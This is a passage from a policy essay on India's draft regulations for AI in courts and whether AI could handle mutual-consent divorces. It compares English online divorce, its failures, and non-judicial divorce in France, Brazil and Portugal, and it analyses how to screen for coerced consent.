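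This is a fair criticism of regulation 7, but regulation 20 already bans opaque AI wherever it may materially affect a party's lawful rights. If the association is right about neural networks, that ban would keep most current AI out of divorce cases, even under the version of the proposal in which a judge signs. The committee seems to have intended a looser standard, since it defines explainability as the capacity to give an account of the reasoning that a layperson can understand. The definition doesn't require the account to be true, and a chatbot can produce such an account for any decision.

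The association's warning about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, is more damaging to the proposal. The association expected judges and staff with heavy workloads to defer more and more to AI output. The draft makes the judge solely accountable for the decision and rules out blaming the software, which gives judges a reason to check the output but no extra time to do it.

The association also objected on constitutional grounds. The draft doesn't specify the power under which the Supreme Court would make the rules. Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Court regulate its own practice and procedure, but the association argued that it doesn't let the Court bind the High Courts, which make their own rules. Letting each High Court choose its own start date may soften this objection. But if the association is right, the rules would bind family courts only where the High Courts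 had agreed to adopt them, and a High Court that liked Justice Bagchi's idea could decline.

Choudhury reported in *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* that the association, besides asking for stricter rules, wanted to drop the duty on lawyers to declare their own use of AI. It proposed that lawyers instead certify that they had personally checked every citation. Justice Narasimha, who chairs the committee, promised that the judges would consider the association's comments at length.

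The Alternative Law Forum, which provides subsidised legal help, objected to the presumption in favour of AI. In its response, Mrudula and Harikrishnan argue that regulation 16 wrongly requires a cautious judge to justify refusing a tool before anyone has shown that it works. They want the Court to study how judges and staff already use AI, try it in a few courts, publish an independent assessment and only then write the rules. They cite a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of the judges who responded used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% had received any training or information about AI.

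They also worry that private companies would end up running much of the courts' technology. They say that some of their own clients cannot read and struggle with basic smartphone functions. A court that was open all night would do little for a couple with these difficulties unless a person helped them.

Their main recommendation is that the Court revoke regulation 16 entirely, which would remove both the presumption and the draft's only explicit ban on predicting outcomes. They may not have noticed the loss of the ban, because their summary of regulation 20 lists "predictive adjudication" among the absolute prohibitions, although the regulation itself contains no such phrase. Deleting the presumption and moving the proviso to regulation 20 would serve their purpose better.

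The European Union's AI Act treats many uses of AI in court as high-risk and sets conditions on them. The Supreme Court Observer points out that the Indian draft bans some of these uses altogether.

### The law the draft cannot change

Even if the committee dropped every prohibition, AI still could not lawfully grant a divorce. Under Regulation 54, other laws on the subject prevail where they conflict with the regulations, and several of those laws are written on the assumption that a court has a human judge.

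The most direct obstacle is the Family Courts Act, 1984, whose rules for appointing judges don't make sense for software. State governments appoint family court judges with the agreement of the High Court. A candidate generally needs at least seven years in judicial office or as an advocate, although the central government can prescribe other qualifications with the agreement of the Chief Justice of India. Those selecting judges must also look for people committed to protecting marriage and the welfare of children, give preference to women, and appoint nobody past the age of 62.

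In areas without a family court, the petition goes to a district judge. Under Article 233 of the Constitution, the state's Governor appoints district judges in consultation with the High Court, and a candidate from outside government service must have practised as an advocate for at least seven years. Parliament can amend the Family Courts Act by an ordinary majority, but changing Article 233 would take a constitutional amendment.

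Parliament would also have to amend the provisions on consent divorce in each of the marriage laws, or pass one new law that overrode them all. The Hindu Marriage Act requires "the court" to be satisfied before it grants a decree. A court may surely use a tool to help it check a certificate, but it is much harder to argue that a court is satisfied when no judge has considered the case. The Code of Civil Procedure, which generally governs these cases, also requires the judge to sign and date the judgment.

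A High Court couldn't let AI decide mutual-consent divorces just by issuing a circular. Article 227 of the Constitution lets it make rules for lower courts, but those rules must be consistent with existing statutes and need the Governor's approval.

Parliament would probably find it easier to take agreed divorces away from the courts than to make software a judge. If an official registered these divorces instead, the rules on appointing judges would not apply in the same way. Parliament would still have to persuade the Supreme Court that the work was not judicial, because the Court held in 2010 that tribunals taking over judicial work need properly qualified and independent members. Justice Bagchi's term "non-adjudicatory" could support that argument, though the case law on consent makes the term hard to defend for every couple.

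The "absolute" prohibitions would stop a Chief Justice or a committee from making exceptions. But under Regulation 54, if Parliament passed a law allowing AI to grant divorces, that law would override the prohibitions, subject to the Constitution.

### Kerala's rules are already in force

In July 2025, without waiting for the Supreme Court, the Kerala High Court issued an AI policy for the trial courts under it. The policy bars judges from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments. Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal guides, calls Kerala's position the most conservative among the High Courts it compared. Chambers also reports that the policy prohibits generative AI in drafting judgments and requires a person to countersign every AI output.

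Kerala's rules are stricter than the national draft. Under the draft, a judge who had evaluated the case independently could sign a decree that generative AI had written. In Kerala, the judge would apparently have to write the decree, or at least use an ordinary template.

However, Jagran reports that the Kerala High Court has made an AI transcription tool compulsory for recording witness statements across the state. According to Chambers and Partners, Gujarat already uses predictive software to manage its docket, which is closer to Justice Bagchi's plan for early hearings. High Courts can evidently use AI quite extensively under their existing powers, as long as it doesn't decide cases.

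### What other judges have said

Before Justice Bagchi, another senior judge, Justice Manmohan, suggested in November 2025 that AI could decide minor offences, traffic fines and bounced-cheque cases. "They could be decided by AI because these are matters of routine," the Free Press Journal quoted him as saying. Unlike divorces, cheque cases and traffic fines do not change a person's marital status.

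About a week later, former Chief Justice Chandrachud took a similar but more careful position, Thyagarajan reported in *AI-based resolution of cheque bounce cases is feasible*. He thought it possible to contemplate "automated handling" of disputes, such as cheque cases, that have little effect on anyone's basic rights. He pointed to Delhi's virtual courts, which had taken over routine traffic cases that once occupied dozens of magistrates. He said housing and rent cases must stay under human supervision because a vulnerable tenant could lose a home.

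It is unclear which side of that line a consent divorce falls on. Ending a marriage affects a person's life much more than a traffic fine does, and a mistake may affect children and a later marriage. But Chandrachud also suggested an arrangement for road accident claims that might suit consent divorces better. AI would offer the victim an instant award that would bind the insurer, and the victim could accept it or go to a judge. A couple who both chose an AI process and could leave it for a judge would be in a roughly similar position, although a spouse under pressure may not feel free to leave.

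Statements by sitting judges in 2026 were more restrictive. In Moscow on 23 June, Chief Justice Surya Kant said that AI "cannot determine outcomes, assess witness credibility, evaluate evidence or exercise judicial discretion". The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026) reports that he said the draft regulations reflected these limits. He was warmer about AI in Samarkand in October, telling other Asian judges to approach it "with openness and imagination", according to Business Standard's *Balance AI-driven judicial transformation with constitutional values* (2026). But he mentioned using it for research and managing large amounts of information, so his position on who decides cases had not changed.

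Justice N.V. Anjaria of the Supreme Court said in September that AI could be part of the justice system "but cannot be the decision-maker". IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026) reported that he saw a role for AI in finding patterns across hundreds of cases, which he distinguished from deciding an individual case. Neither he nor the Chief Justice was talking about uncontested divorces, and they might make an exception if asked, though their words leave little room for one.

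By 28 November 2026, a week after the Jabalpur speech, Chandrachud's stated views were much closer to theirs. He said the best use of AI in a court was "the boring one": transcription, translation, listing cases and checking papers for defects. His five principles for judicial AI included human oversight of every decision. One reason he gave, IANS reported, was that an appeal cannot hold a language model to account as it can a judge, which applies to small cases as much as large ones.

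His view probably changed in substance. In 2025 he was willing to consider automated decisions in some cheque cases, but a rule that a human decides and signs every case rules them out. One could read "automated handling" as something a judge would still approve, since he had always been cautious and said even in 2025 that AI should enhance judgment and not replace it. But the instant accident award is hard to read that way. In the later speech he did not return to cheque cases or say that he had changed his mind, but he talked about courts finding invented judgments, and invented passages from real ones, in the material before them. That may be part of the reason for the change.

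## Ways to run an agreed divorce without a full court hearing

India could relieve judges of most of the work in agreed divorces without letting AI decide anything. England and Wales grant about 100,000 divorces a year, nearly all through a website, and the judges who make the orders don't read the files. France, Brazil and Portugal let many couples who agree divorce without a judge. None of these systems depends on AI. England's best-documented failures came from ordinary software and a mistaken click, and several human checkers also missed the larger one.

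### One petition, from filing to decree

Suppose the couple in the earlier timeline, who separated on 1 January 2025 and filed on 10 January 2026, own a flat and have a six-year-old daughter. Their petition goes through nine steps. Some suit ordinary software that applies the same fixed rules to every case. Others suit a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can read and write text.

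| Step | Who could do the routine work | When a judge should look | What a mistake looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Fixed rules that match each spouse to an official record, or a clerk | The records conflict | A brother logs in as the wife |
| Proof of marriage | A language model reads the certificate and a clerk confirms it | There is no certificate | The model misreads the wedding date |
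| Dates of separation | Fixed rules | The papers conflict, or the couple want the year waived | The software accepts a petition a day early |
| Settlement terms | A language model lists the terms and the gaps | There are children, or the terms look lopsided | A summary leaves out a condition |
| Statements at the first motion | Software records and transcribes them | Always, under present law | "I agree if he pays" becomes "I agree" |
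| Waiting period | Fixed rules | The couple ask for a waiver | The system ignores an email withdrawing consent |
| Second motion | Software arranges and records it | Always, under present law | The system treats silence as consent |
| Draft decree | A template filled in from the checked record | The terms are unusual | The decree carries another couple's terms |
| Issue and registration | Fixed rules or a clerk | Someone reports an error | The notice goes to an old address |

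A language model would mainly help with reading the documents, because marriage certificates come in many languages and lawyers draft settlements differently. Fixed rules are better for dates, since they give the same answer every time and testers can check them in advance. A template is better for the decree, which needs no original wording.

A model could save the most trouble by checking the settlement. Suppose the husband agrees to pay 20 lakh rupees (two million) in two instalments, and the wife agrees to give up her share of the flat after the second. A model could check that each instalment has a date and that the flat's description matches the title deed, and flag that the agreement leaves out their daughter's school fees. The couple could then fix these problems before the case is listed, instead of learning about them from a judge and having to come back another day.

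An agreement might require the wife to give up her share of the flat after the husband pays her 20 lakh rupees. If the model's summary leaves out the word "after", a judge who reads only the summary might approve a decree under which she loses the flat before she has the money. Printing the original clause beside each line of the summary would make this mistake much easier to catch.

A model could also spot conflicts between documents. If the petition gives January 2025 as the date of separation, but a rent agreement from May names both spouses as residents, someone should ask why. But the software shouldn't reject the petition, because under Indian law spouses can share a home and still count as separated.

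An early mistake can also cause later ones. If the system records the wrong wedding date, every later calculation that uses it may be wrong too, and correcting the date doesn't help unless the system reruns those calculations. Staff in England corrected wedding dates in four cases but missed that the later calculations had to be rerun.

The two steps where the spouses speak for themselves are the hardest to automate. Software can book the call, confirm who is on it and store the recording, but even a transcript with no obvious problems doesn't show whether a spouse is speaking freely.

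### How the English website works

HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts in England and Wales, began moving divorce online in 2017. A new law removed fault from divorce in April 2022. One spouse or both can now apply by stating that the marriage has broken down irretrievably, and the court must accept the statement as conclusive. If only one spouse applies, the other can almost never contest or delay the divorce.

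*The Lord Chancellor v 79 Divorced Couples*, by the judges McFarlane and Roberts (2024), gives the clearest account of who handles each step. Staff at a service centre check the application, process the fee and issue the application. After 20 weeks, the applicant can confirm that they still want the divorce and ask for a conditional order, which confirms that they are entitled to one. A legal adviser employed by the court then checks the file and certifies it if everything is in order. District judges in Birmingham make the conditional orders in lists of several hundred cases, and they "do not have the time, to consider the individual cases". Six weeks after the conditional order, the applicant can ask for the final order that ends the marriage. In a standard case, no judge or legal adviser is involved in that last step.

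So the legal adviser in effect approves the divorce, and the judge's approval is a formality that takes very little judicial time. HMCTS (2026) counted 10,937 conditional orders across the country in July 2026. If a typical list holds 300 cases, judges dealt with all of them in about 36 lists. Applicants filed 96% of that month's new applications digitally.

That is close to what Justice Bagchi wants, and it affects a large share of family court work. Divorces and similar cases made up 41% of new cases in England's family courts in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Family court* (2026). But England got there mostly because the British Parliament changed the law. Its courts no longer ask whether both spouses consent or how long they have lived apart. Consent isn't required, and only 27% of applications in 2025 were joint. An Indian system would still have to check both consent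 and the length of separation.

England also handles money separately from the divorce itself. The Ministry of Justice's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026) recorded 49,067 applications for financial orders in 2025, and about three quarters of those in the last three months of the year were uncontested. Some couples who agree on everything therefore still bring their settlement to court in separate proceedings, which the divorce figures do not include. Indian couples usually put all their terms into one petition. Copying only the English divorce procedure would therefore understate what the full system costs.

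Divorce through the website still normally takes at least six months, because couples must wait 20 weeks before the conditional order and six weeks after it. If the Indian couple had applied in England on 10 January 2026, and staff had issued the application the same day, they could have been divorced on 11 July at the earliest. In India, with the ordinary waiting period, the earliest date was 10 July.

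Most couples take longer than the minimum. In the last quarter of 2025, joint applicants waited an average of 31 weeks for the conditional order and 48 for the final order, while sole applicants waited 38 and 57. The medians for all divorces were 28 and 38 weeks. The Ministry of Justice considers the medians a better guide than the averages, which a few very old cases push up. Today's Family Lawyer's *Latest family court statistics paint ‘stark picture’ of access to justice* (2026) gives averages of 39 and 67 weeks for all divorces in January to March 2026.

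Much of this delay probably comes from the couples. Joint applicants took roughly 17 weeks to get from one order to the next, although the law requires only six and the portal can issue a final order within minutes. The 17-week figure is approximate because it is the gap between two averages that cover different groups of couples. Many couples presumably wait until they have settled their finances, and more automation would not help them.

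### Seventy-nine divorces granted a day early

English law bars divorce applications in the first year of marriage, which courts count as a year and a day, so a couple who married on 1 April 2021 could apply from 2 April 2022. The portal should have blocked earlier applications, but from April 2022 a fault let people apply on their first anniversary, a day too early.

A judge noticed one of these cases in November 2022. HMCTS fixed the fault and dealt with that case, but it didn't look for others. In April 2024 a legal adviser noticed another, and HMCTS then searched for all such cases and found 96. Four of them dated from after the fix, because the applicants had entered the wrong wedding date and staff had corrected it without noticing that the correct date made the application too early.

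The portal was handling just under 10,000 divorces a month, so the fault affected only about one application in 800 while it lasted. But 79 of the couples already had final orders by the time anyone searched. At least 11 people had remarried, and courts had made 17 final orders about money.

The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, asked the High Court to declare that these marriages had ended. Earlier judgments, including one from 1990, had treated a divorce on a premature application as void. If the court had followed them, the 79 couples would still have been married to each other, and any new marriages would have been void.

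McFarlane and Roberts refused to follow them. They found it "inconceivable" that Parliament had meant a one-day error to cancel a divorce automatically, given the harm to new spouses, to children and to people who had divided their property. They held that the divorces were voidable, meaning each stood unless a court set it aside. They gave the spouses until the end of January 2025 to ask for that, and said they would otherwise declare the marriages over. The result seems clearly right, although none of the couples took part in the hearing, so nobody argued the other side.

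Judges in Delhi can already waive both the year of separation and the waiting period, so an Indian court might excuse a mistake about a date, but probably not one about consent.

HMCTS deserves most of the blame for these errors because its software was bad, but people also failed to catch them. Staff issued every one of those applications, a legal adviser certified it and a judge made the order. The staff and the adviser only had to compare two dates, yet people noticed only two of the nearly one hundred early applications.

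People had also made this error before the 2022 fault. The Judiciary of England and Wales (2019) recorded that some divorces came to light in 2018 in which the petition had been filed within a year of the wedding, or before the couple had been apart for long enough. One of the English cases, *M v P*, was an agreed divorce based on two years of separation, but the couple had been married for only 21 months when the petition was filed.

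A final human check is less useful than it sounds, at least for routine facts, because people are bad at spotting a rare error in a long run of files that are nearly all fine. Testing the software on borderline dates, such as the anniversary, would have worked better than asking a judge to look again.

A faulty rule in software gets every case of the same type wrong until somebody finds out, whereas a tired clerk gets only some wrong. But software errors are easier to trace, because HMCTS could find all the affected couples with one search once it decided to look. The judges thought that if HMCTS had investigated properly in November 2022, almost none of the 79 couples would have had a final order. A court that automates any part of a divorce should have to search its old files whenever it finds a fault.

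### The wrong click in Williams v Williams

The other well-known English failure came from a human mistake rather than a software fault. According to the High Court's *Williams v Williams* (2024), Mrs Williams applied for a divorce in January 2023, after 21 years of marriage, and had her conditional order by August. She and her husband were still in court over money, and she had not told her solicitors to ask for the final order. On 3 October, someone at the firm who meant to apply for a different client opened the Williams file by mistake and sent the request at 5.14pm, and the final order came through at 5.35pm.

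The firm noticed two days later and asked the court to set aside the final divorce order. A deputy judge tried to do so, but his or her order lacked a main verb and called Mrs Williams "our client", wording apparently copied from the solicitors. Sir Andrew McFarlane, the head of the family courts, later cancelled the deputy judge's order and refused to revive the marriage. He held that the solicitors had general authority to act for Mrs Williams, that the court was entitled to accept their application, and that a final order that followed the correct procedure "should stand for all the world". He would have declined to set the divorce aside even if he'd had the power, because everyone else has to be able to rely on it.

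Mrs Williams wanted a divorce and could have asked for the final order at any time since 21 September, so the headline "Law firm divorces wrong couple", though fair, is slightly misleading. She did lose control over the timing, which mattered because the finances were unsettled. Her husband worried about the effect on his will and his taxes.

An Indian court would probably treat such a case differently, because both spouses must still consent on the day of the decree. A wife whose lawyer had confirmed the second motion by accident would have a good argument that the court never had her consent.

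The simplest way to prevent the problem is to slow down the last step. If the portal had held the request for three days, the firm would have caught its mistake in time. HMCTS wrote to Mr Williams on the day of the order, but he didn't find out until eight days later. A text message to both spouses before the order, with a link to stop it, would have been more useful than a letter afterwards. An Indian system should also make each spouse confirm the request personally, since a check on the lawyer's login would have found nothing wrong in this case.

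### Countries that leave out the judge

France removed judges from most agreed divorces in January 2017, under a law passed the previous November. Each spouse must have a separate lawyer. The lawyers draft an agreement, the spouses wait at least 15 days after receiving it, and all four people sign. A notary, who in France is a legally trained public official, then files the agreement, and the divorce takes effect. The notary checks the form of the agreement and that the spouses waited the 15 days, but not whether the terms are fair.

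The weakest part of the French scheme is its treatment of children. If a child is old enough to understand, the parents must explain that he or she may ask to speak to a judge, and the case goes to court if the child asks. The six-year-old in the Indian example might not understand the option, and few older children would want to be the reason their parents went to court. If the child does not ask, no public official reviews the arrangements made for him or her.

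Brazil has been more careful. Its Law 11.441 of 2007 let couples divorce by signing a deed before a notary, with at least one lawyer present, but only if they had no children who were minors or legally incapable. In 2024 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts and notaries, opened this route to couples with such children, provided a judge has first settled custody, visits and maintenance. Notaries can also handle these divorces by video, which gives couples in remote places much of the access that Justice Bagchi wants.

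In Portugal, a couple who agree to divorce apply to the civil registry, which also records births and marriages. The registrar calls them to a meeting and reads their agreements. Under the Civil Code, the registrar must ask them to change any terms that fail to protect one of them or their children, and the case moves to a court if they refuse. A public prosecutor separately reviews the arrangements for young children. The registry charges a fixed fee, which has been around €280.

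Portugal's system fits Indian law best. An official meets both spouses, reviews the settlement and can refuse approval, which preserves most of what the Hindu Marriage Act requires of a judge. France relies instead on two lawyers, one for each spouse. Having their own lawyer is valuable for a spouse under pressure, but two lawyers can easily cost more than a short hearing.

### Kerala's round-the-clock court for cheque cases

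Kerala opened the 24x7 ON ("open and networked") Court in Kollam in November 2024 to handle cheque dishonour cases. People can file complaints and documents through a website at any hour, and they pay fees and follow the case online. Lawyers and parties can appear by video, and an accused person can apply for bail without travelling to the courthouse.

A magistrate decides the cases. The court accepts filings at any hour but does not hold hearings overnight. A divorce court could work the same way, with couples filing at midnight and a family court judge hearing them by video the following week.

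Kerala's High Court has also banned trial judges from using AI to reach decisions, so the state evidently sees no conflict between highly digital courts and entirely human judgments. Cheque cases are harder to put online than agreed divorces because the accused often doesn't want to take part, while both spouses in a consent divorce have asked to. But they are easier in another respect, because a bank has records of a bounced cheque, and no similar record shows that a spouse consented freely.

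### Three designs for India

If AI decided agreed divorces alone, each case would cost very little once the system existed. The system would never lose a file, and it would read every page of the settlement, which a busy judge may not. The English record offers some support for this option, since human checkers missed errors that any properly tested program would have caught. But no country appears to let AI grant a divorce, so nobody knows how well it would do. Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not building a "robot judge", though the country is often cited as having one.

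With the statutory waiting period still in place, the AI could save only the time couples spend waiting for a hearing date and the days they lose to adjournments. Fixed rules can already handle the dates and papers, so the AI would be left to judge whether both spouses really consent and whether the terms are fair to a child. Its mistakes would be hardest to see on those questions, and no named person would have made the decision. The statutes and the draft Regulations also forbid this design.

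The second design, in which AI prepares the file and a judge signs the decree, could begin under existing law in most states. How well it protects the spouses depends almost entirely on what the judge does before signing. A judge who has a clean file and a list of possible problems, and who speaks to both spouses for ten minutes, probably protects them better than one who has to find the marriage certificate during the hearing. If the judge signs 300 decrees in a morning, the review adds little protection. Signing in bulk saves far more time than speaking to each couple, so a court with a long backlog will gradually adopt it.

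England avoids some of this by having a legal adviser examine each file before the judge's list. India could similarly train court officers to check the papers and send doubtful cases to the judge. That would cost more than software alone but less than judges, and a named person would be responsible for the check. But the draft Regulations would still require the judge's own evaluation, so an Indian judge could not simply copy the Birmingham lists.

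Taking agreed divorces out of the courts would free the most judicial time and meet most of Justice Bagchi's aims without AI. A registrar or two lawyers would complete the divorce, and the family court would see only couples who no longer agreed or whose papers raised doubts. The process could also be quick if Parliament shortened the waiting period, which is 15 days in France. A registrar who skipped the interview could be disciplined, and a client could sue a careless lawyer.

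The marriage officers who conduct civil weddings under the Special Marriage Act are a better choice than notaries to handle agreed divorces in India. They already check identities, ages and notice periods, and Parliament could have them trained to interview divorcing couples as Portuguese registrars do. Indian notaries mostly witness signatures and certify copies, and they don't have the role or standing of notaries in France or Brazil. Some Indian couples already sign "divorce agreements" before a notary and believe they are divorced, although under the Hindu Marriage Act such a paper doesn't end a marriage unless a recognised custom allows it. Giving notaries power over divorce would make that confusion worse.

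These procedures would lower costs and also change who pays them. Requiring two lawyers per couple would shut out many of the people Justice Bagchi hopes to help, unless legal aid paid the fees. A registrar with a fixed fee would be cheaper for the couple, but the state would have to pay for the registrar's time. An interview takes about as long with a registrar as with a judge, so the saving comes from registrars being less scarce than judges.

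Divorce by registrar looks like the best of these options for couples without young children, provided that the registrar sees each spouse and can refuse the divorce. Couples with young children could follow the Brazilian route, in which a judge approves the arrangements for the child and the registrar does the rest. AI could still read the certificates and settlements in either office, where a person could catch its mistakes before the decree. But Parliament would first have to pass a law allowing this, and until it does, Indian courts can try only the design in which a judge signs the decree.

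## Checking that both spouses consent freely

Checking that both spouses consent freely is the hardest part of a mutual-consent divorce to give to AI. A spouse under pressure usually says the same thing as a willing one, and the person applying the pressure may have told her what to say. AI would probably be most useful for questioning each spouse in private and referring worrying answers to a trained person. It would be much less reliable at judging whether a spouse's consent is free.

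Courts also rarely find out when they misjudge consent. If a husband threatens his wife into signing and she never complains, the file looks like a successful consent divorce. A developer who trained a model on past cases would teach it to treat such files as valid, and testing the model on the same files would overstate its accuracy.

### How a spouse can agree without wanting to

Some spouses say they never knew what they were signing. In *Champa Kumari vs Vishant Sagar* (Jharkhand High Court, 2026), a wife said that her husband and his family had beaten her while she was pregnant, and that in hospital she was made to sign papers she knew nothing about. She dated this to 13 June 2024. According to the family court's record, the couple had filed for divorce the day before, and on 13 June a mediation centre reported that both stood by their decision. The divorce decree was issued on 17 August.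 She said she learned of it in October, when her husband sent her a copy.

The High Court cancelled the divorce, according to LiveLaw's *Jharkhand High Court Sets Aside Mutual Consent Divorce Decree* (2026). The ruling doesn't prove her account of the hospital, because the couple also disagreed about when they had married. The record gave April 2023, but she said April 2024, which would put the petition less than two months after the wedding. Software that compared the petition with a marriage register might have caught that discrepancy, but it would not have detected the beating.

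Other wives have made similar claims. In a judgment reproduced by Law Web (2017), one told the Jharkhand High Court that her signatures had been taken on blank paper. Another told the Madhya Pradesh High Court (2025) that she had been of unsound mind, and produced a psychiatrist's prescriptions. In Court Kutchehry's *Padam Singh Vs Reema @ Virender Kaur*, a wife said her husband had drugged her before she gave her statement in May 2009, and that she was again unfit to give one in November. If she was right, two appearances six months apart did not reveal that she was unfit.

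Bargaining over money and criminal cases is probably a more common source of pressure than drugs or blank paper. Cruelty by a husband or his relatives is a crime in India, and couples who settle often agree to end the prosecution as part of the deal. Latest Laws reproduces a settlement in which a husband was to pay his wife and her son 28 lakh rupees in stages. He would pay 8 lakh when a complaint case before a magistrate ended and 6 lakh when a court set aside a maintenance order, so half the money depended on closing other cases. A wife who is short of money might drop a true complaint under such pressure, and a husband might pay to escape a false one. But willing couples also want their other cases closed, so a judge can't tell from the terms alone whether either spouse was pressured.

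In a case that reached the Punjab and Haryana High Court, a wife had given up all alimony and left her two children with her husband. The couple recorded that they had accepted these terms in the presence of elders and relatives from both families. Elders may protect a wife from a bad bargain or push her into one, and no one can tell which happened from a written record that they were present.

A spouse who gives up money for a quick divorce can also be choosing freely. An abused wife may want the divorce very much, and refusing it would keep her married to the man she is trying to leave. When the terms look unfair, the court should usually question them before it considers refusing the divorce.

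In India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, 29% of women aged 18 to 49 who had ever been married reported physical or sexual violence by a husband, and most women who had suffered violence had told nobody. The survey didn't measure how many consent divorces involve violence, and violence during a marriage doesn't prove that anyone forced a spouse to end it. But a court that waits for a spouse to raise the subject will miss many cases of violence.

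### How a short hearing misses pressure

In *Priyanka Devi Versus Satish Kumar* (Justice Chandrashekhar, 2022), the wife said she had been threatened into signing the petition. The family court judge had checked for free consent by recording a statement from each spouse and having them sign it. This check adds little, because a spouse who signed the petition under threat will usually sign the statement too.

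Five and a half years after the family court's judgment, the High Court dismissed her case under the bar on appeals against consent decrees, without considering whether the threat was real. By contrast, its October 2026 ruling lets a spouse appeal when consent itself is in question. This helps a spouse who discovers the problem and can afford a lawyer.

A careful judge can do more, by speaking to each spouse alone or sending them to a counsellor who will. This takes time, and Section 13B leaves the judge to decide whether to do it. In one marriage that ended by agreement, a mediator appointed through the Supreme Court met the spouses by video on nine dates in three weeks, sometimes together and sometimes separately (Supreme Court of India, 2026). Few couples in an ordinary family court will get that much mediation. The example suggests that meeting by video matters less than how long the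 conversation lasts and who else can hear it.

A spouse with second thoughts also needs to know that she can still say no, and recent rulings make this confusing. The Delhi High Court held in November 2026 that a spouse may withdraw consent to the divorce even after signing a mediated settlement (Thapliyal, 2026, *Spouse Can't Be Forced To Proceed With Mutual Divorce After Withdrawing Consent*). Three months earlier, the Jharkhand High Court had held that nobody can abandon a signed, court-mediated settlement merely by changing their mind, LiveLaw reported. The rulings may be compatible if promises about money bind the spouses but consent to the divorce does not. A frightened wife is unlikely to work that out herself, but an automated message in her own language, sent before the second motion, could explain it at almost no cost.

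Even a long interview would not expose some deceptions, because when both spouses want to mislead the court, neither has a reason to tell the interviewer the truth. SCC Online describes a wife who agreed to a divorce and later said it had been a sham to help her husband get work abroad. The Punjab and Haryana High Court refused to undo the divorce.

Most of these judgments record only what one spouse alleged. Nobody seems to have interviewed a sample of spouses after their consent divorces in India to find out how often short hearings fail to detect pressure.

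### Research on screening

The closest research comes from family mediation in the United States, where mediators need to know about violence before they put a couple in the same room. *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial at a law-school clinic. The trial compared the clinic's usual screening with a questionnaire about specific acts, such as being pushed or choked by a partner. Mediators who relied on the usual screening missed about half the cases in which someone reported violence on the questionnaire.

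That finding is the most useful for India, because it suggests that people will disclose violence when asked about particular acts. "Do you agree freely?" is a worse question, because many people who have been hit don't think of themselves as victims of violence, and a wife who fears for her children may think that she does agree.

In a later trial, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned nearly 200 cases with serious reported violence to mediation in separate rooms, mediation by video or ordinary litigation. They concluded that mediation could be a suitable alternative to court if both parents were willing and the safety measures were strong. But trained staff had already screened these families, so the trial is no evidence that a video call by itself protects anyone.

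The American questionnaires would need changes before an Indian court used them. Their questions are mostly about the partner, while Champa Kumari's complaint was also about her mother-in-law and sister-in-law. An Indian version should cover dowry, threats from either family, and who will house the wife after the divorce. The exact error rates would probably be different in India, since the clinic's clients were separating parents in one American town, with their own reasons to speak or keep quiet. The general lesson about asking specific questions seems much more likely to apply there.

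There is less evidence on AI. Nobody appears to have tested a language model on statements by divorcing couples where researchers later established who had been under pressure. Tests on written accounts of abuse are easier to run, but the task is also easier for the model because the writer has already disclosed the abuse. A divorce court mainly needs to find abused spouses who haven't disclosed it.

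Research on lie detection is closer to the court's problem. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had AI judge whether people in recordings were telling the truth. In one of their main results, the AI identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the true statements, because it judged that most people were lying. In other settings, it believed too many people. Models have improved a great deal since then, and newer ones may do better. But even a more capable model can't detect a lie if the recording contains no sign of it, and a wife who has been coached well may show no sign.

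### What a fairly good tool would flag

Even a much better tool would raise mostly false alarms, because most couples who file together probably do agree. Suppose that 300 of every 10,000 joint petitions involve serious pressure, and that a tool catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. All three figures are assumptions, and the last two are generous to the tool. It would flag 240 petitions correctly and 970 wrongly.

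The tool would flag 240 of the 300 petitions in which a spouse was under pressure and miss the other 60. It would also flag 970 of the 9,700 petitions in which neither spouse was. About one in five of the 1,210 flags would therefore be correct, and a court that refused every flagged divorce would wrongly refuse about four couples for each one it protected.

The result depends heavily on how common pressure is. If it affected 1,000 petitions instead of 300, the same tool would flag 1,700 petitions, and 47% of those flags would be correct, but it would miss 200 petitions that involved pressure. With the error rates from Markowitz and Levine's result, and pressure in 300 petitions, a tool would flag about 8,100 of the 10,000, which is little better than flagging every petition.

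So a person has to follow up. The table compares interviewing only the flagged couples with interviewing everyone, on the assumption that a counsellor needs two hours per petition to see each spouse alone and write a note, that an hour costs the court 500 rupees, and that the counsellor recognises pressure in 70% of the cases where it exists.

| | Flagged couples only | Every couple |
|---|---|---|
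| Petitions followed up | 1,210 | 10,000 |
| Counsellor hours | 2,420 | 20,000 |
| Cost in rupees | 12.1 lakh | 1 crore |
| Pressured cases recognised | 168 | 210 |
| Pressured cases missed | 132 | 90 |

If a counsellor works 1,500 hours a year, following up the flagged cases would take fewer than two counsellors, while interviewing every couple would take more than thirteen. The follow-up would cost about 121 rupees per petition, averaged over all petitions, so cost is a poor reason to leave it out. Interviewing every couple would find 42 more pressured cases, at about 2.1 lakh rupees for each additional case. That might be worth paying, but the government would have to decide.

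The follow-up interviews could also put someone in danger. If the court interviews only the couples whose answers raised concerns, a violent husband who gets a summons will guess that his wife's answers led to it. To reduce this risk, the court could add interviews with 440 couples picked at random from those the tool passed. This would take another 880 hours, but it would give every spouse an innocent explanation for the summons.

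A simpler check would be to search court records for pending cases, which could show the judge that one spouse has accused the other of violence, without anyone having to guess at her state of mind. The search would have to use the courts' own records because some couples don't disclose all their lawsuits. In a bitter divorce case that the Supreme Court decided in January 2026, the husband and wife each gave the judges an incomplete list, and the judges had to ask two High Courts for the details.

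### Impostors and deepfakes

Impostors have already obtained divorces in India by appearing in person before human judges. In *Sarabjit Singh vs Ms. Gurpal Kaur*, Justice Gambhir (2012) described how a Delhi court heard a joint petition on 9 April 2008, waived the waiting period and granted the divorce on 22 April. The file held photographs of both spouses, sworn statements and copies of identity documents. The Delhi court also had the wife return to confirm that she had cashed a settlement cheque.

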